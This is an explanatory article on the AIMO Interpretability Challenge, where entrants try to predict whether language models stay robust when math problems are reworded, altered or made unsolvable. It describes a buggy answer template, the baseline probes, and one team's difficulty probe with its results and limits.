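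Mathematicians generate variants by writing a symbolic template for each problem, which is a program that recomputes the answer from new inputs. One template takes the sides BC, CA and AB of a triangle, calculates the length of a segment BE as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms, and returns $m+n$. With BC = 10, CA = 12 and AB = 4, the length is 650/497 and the answer is 1,147.

A template's program can also compute the wrong answer. If AB is 3 instead, the length is 1250/1781 and the answer should be 3,031. These sides satisfy the template's stated constraints, but the program tries only denominators below 1,000, so it would return a different answer. A model that solved this variant correctly would be marked wrong unless the organisers excluded such inputs.

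Other changes rename variables, add typos or irrelevant details, reword the problem, or move it to a different setting, all without changing the answer. Another kind makes the problem unsolvable, and the model should then report that no solution exists. These changes can affect even strong models. Rewording the triangle problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the last token of the prompt was 58.37% accurate, with a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, so its advantage over guessing is uncertain. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was 69.23% accurate, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

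They planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 and hold a workshop on 11 or 12 December. As of 5 December, no final results appear to be public. The best evidence so far comes from one team's report, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*

Participants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge have to tell which AI "truly understands the problem", according to its website. But Ishraq and colleagues found 20 cases where the organisers had labelled two of the four smaller models on the same problem. Both models had the same label in all 20, so robustness seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model.

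They therefore built a difficulty probe, which uses a model's activations on the prompt to predict how many tokens a reference model would need to solve the problem. They trained it on 497 olympiad problems without any robustness labels, then predicted that models would be robust on the easier problems.

| Method | Hidden cases, small models (14) | Hidden cases, main track (21) | Labelled cases (34) |
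|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed guess per model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem text | – | 12 | 24 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 | 14 | 28 |

The probe got the most cases right in every column, but it led by only one or two on the hidden cases. Its result on the labelled cases is less independent than it looks, because the team had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. Under a distribution shift to another collection of problems, MATH, the relation between easiness and robustness reversed, and the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

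The labels may explain why. A model counts as non-robust if any one kind of change lowers its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. On MATH, moving the problem to a different setting had that effect in 86% of cases. On the olympiad problems, the most common cause was an added premise that contradicted the rest, though this is based on only seven problems. One of the smaller models, when given contradictory problems, detected the contradiction in none of 274 attempts. Many of the olympiad labels may therefore record whether a model checks the premises, which is a narrower question than whether its reasoning is sound.

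Ishraq and colleagues also doubt the organisers' 58% baseline, which comes from the best-scoring layer. The average over all layers was 50.1%, and when they chose the layer without using the test cases, accuracy was 55.2%.

Their difficulty probe also bears on the dispute about causes. They pushed one model's activations along the probe's difficulty direction. This changed the probe's estimate in later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a larger change might have had an effect.

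A predictor can score well on a small labelled set and still do poorly on hidden cases. The team's most promising earlier candidate, a measure of how familiar the problem's text was to the model, had an AUC of 0.867 on the labelled cases. It got 4 of the 14 hidden cases right, fewer than guessing would on average.
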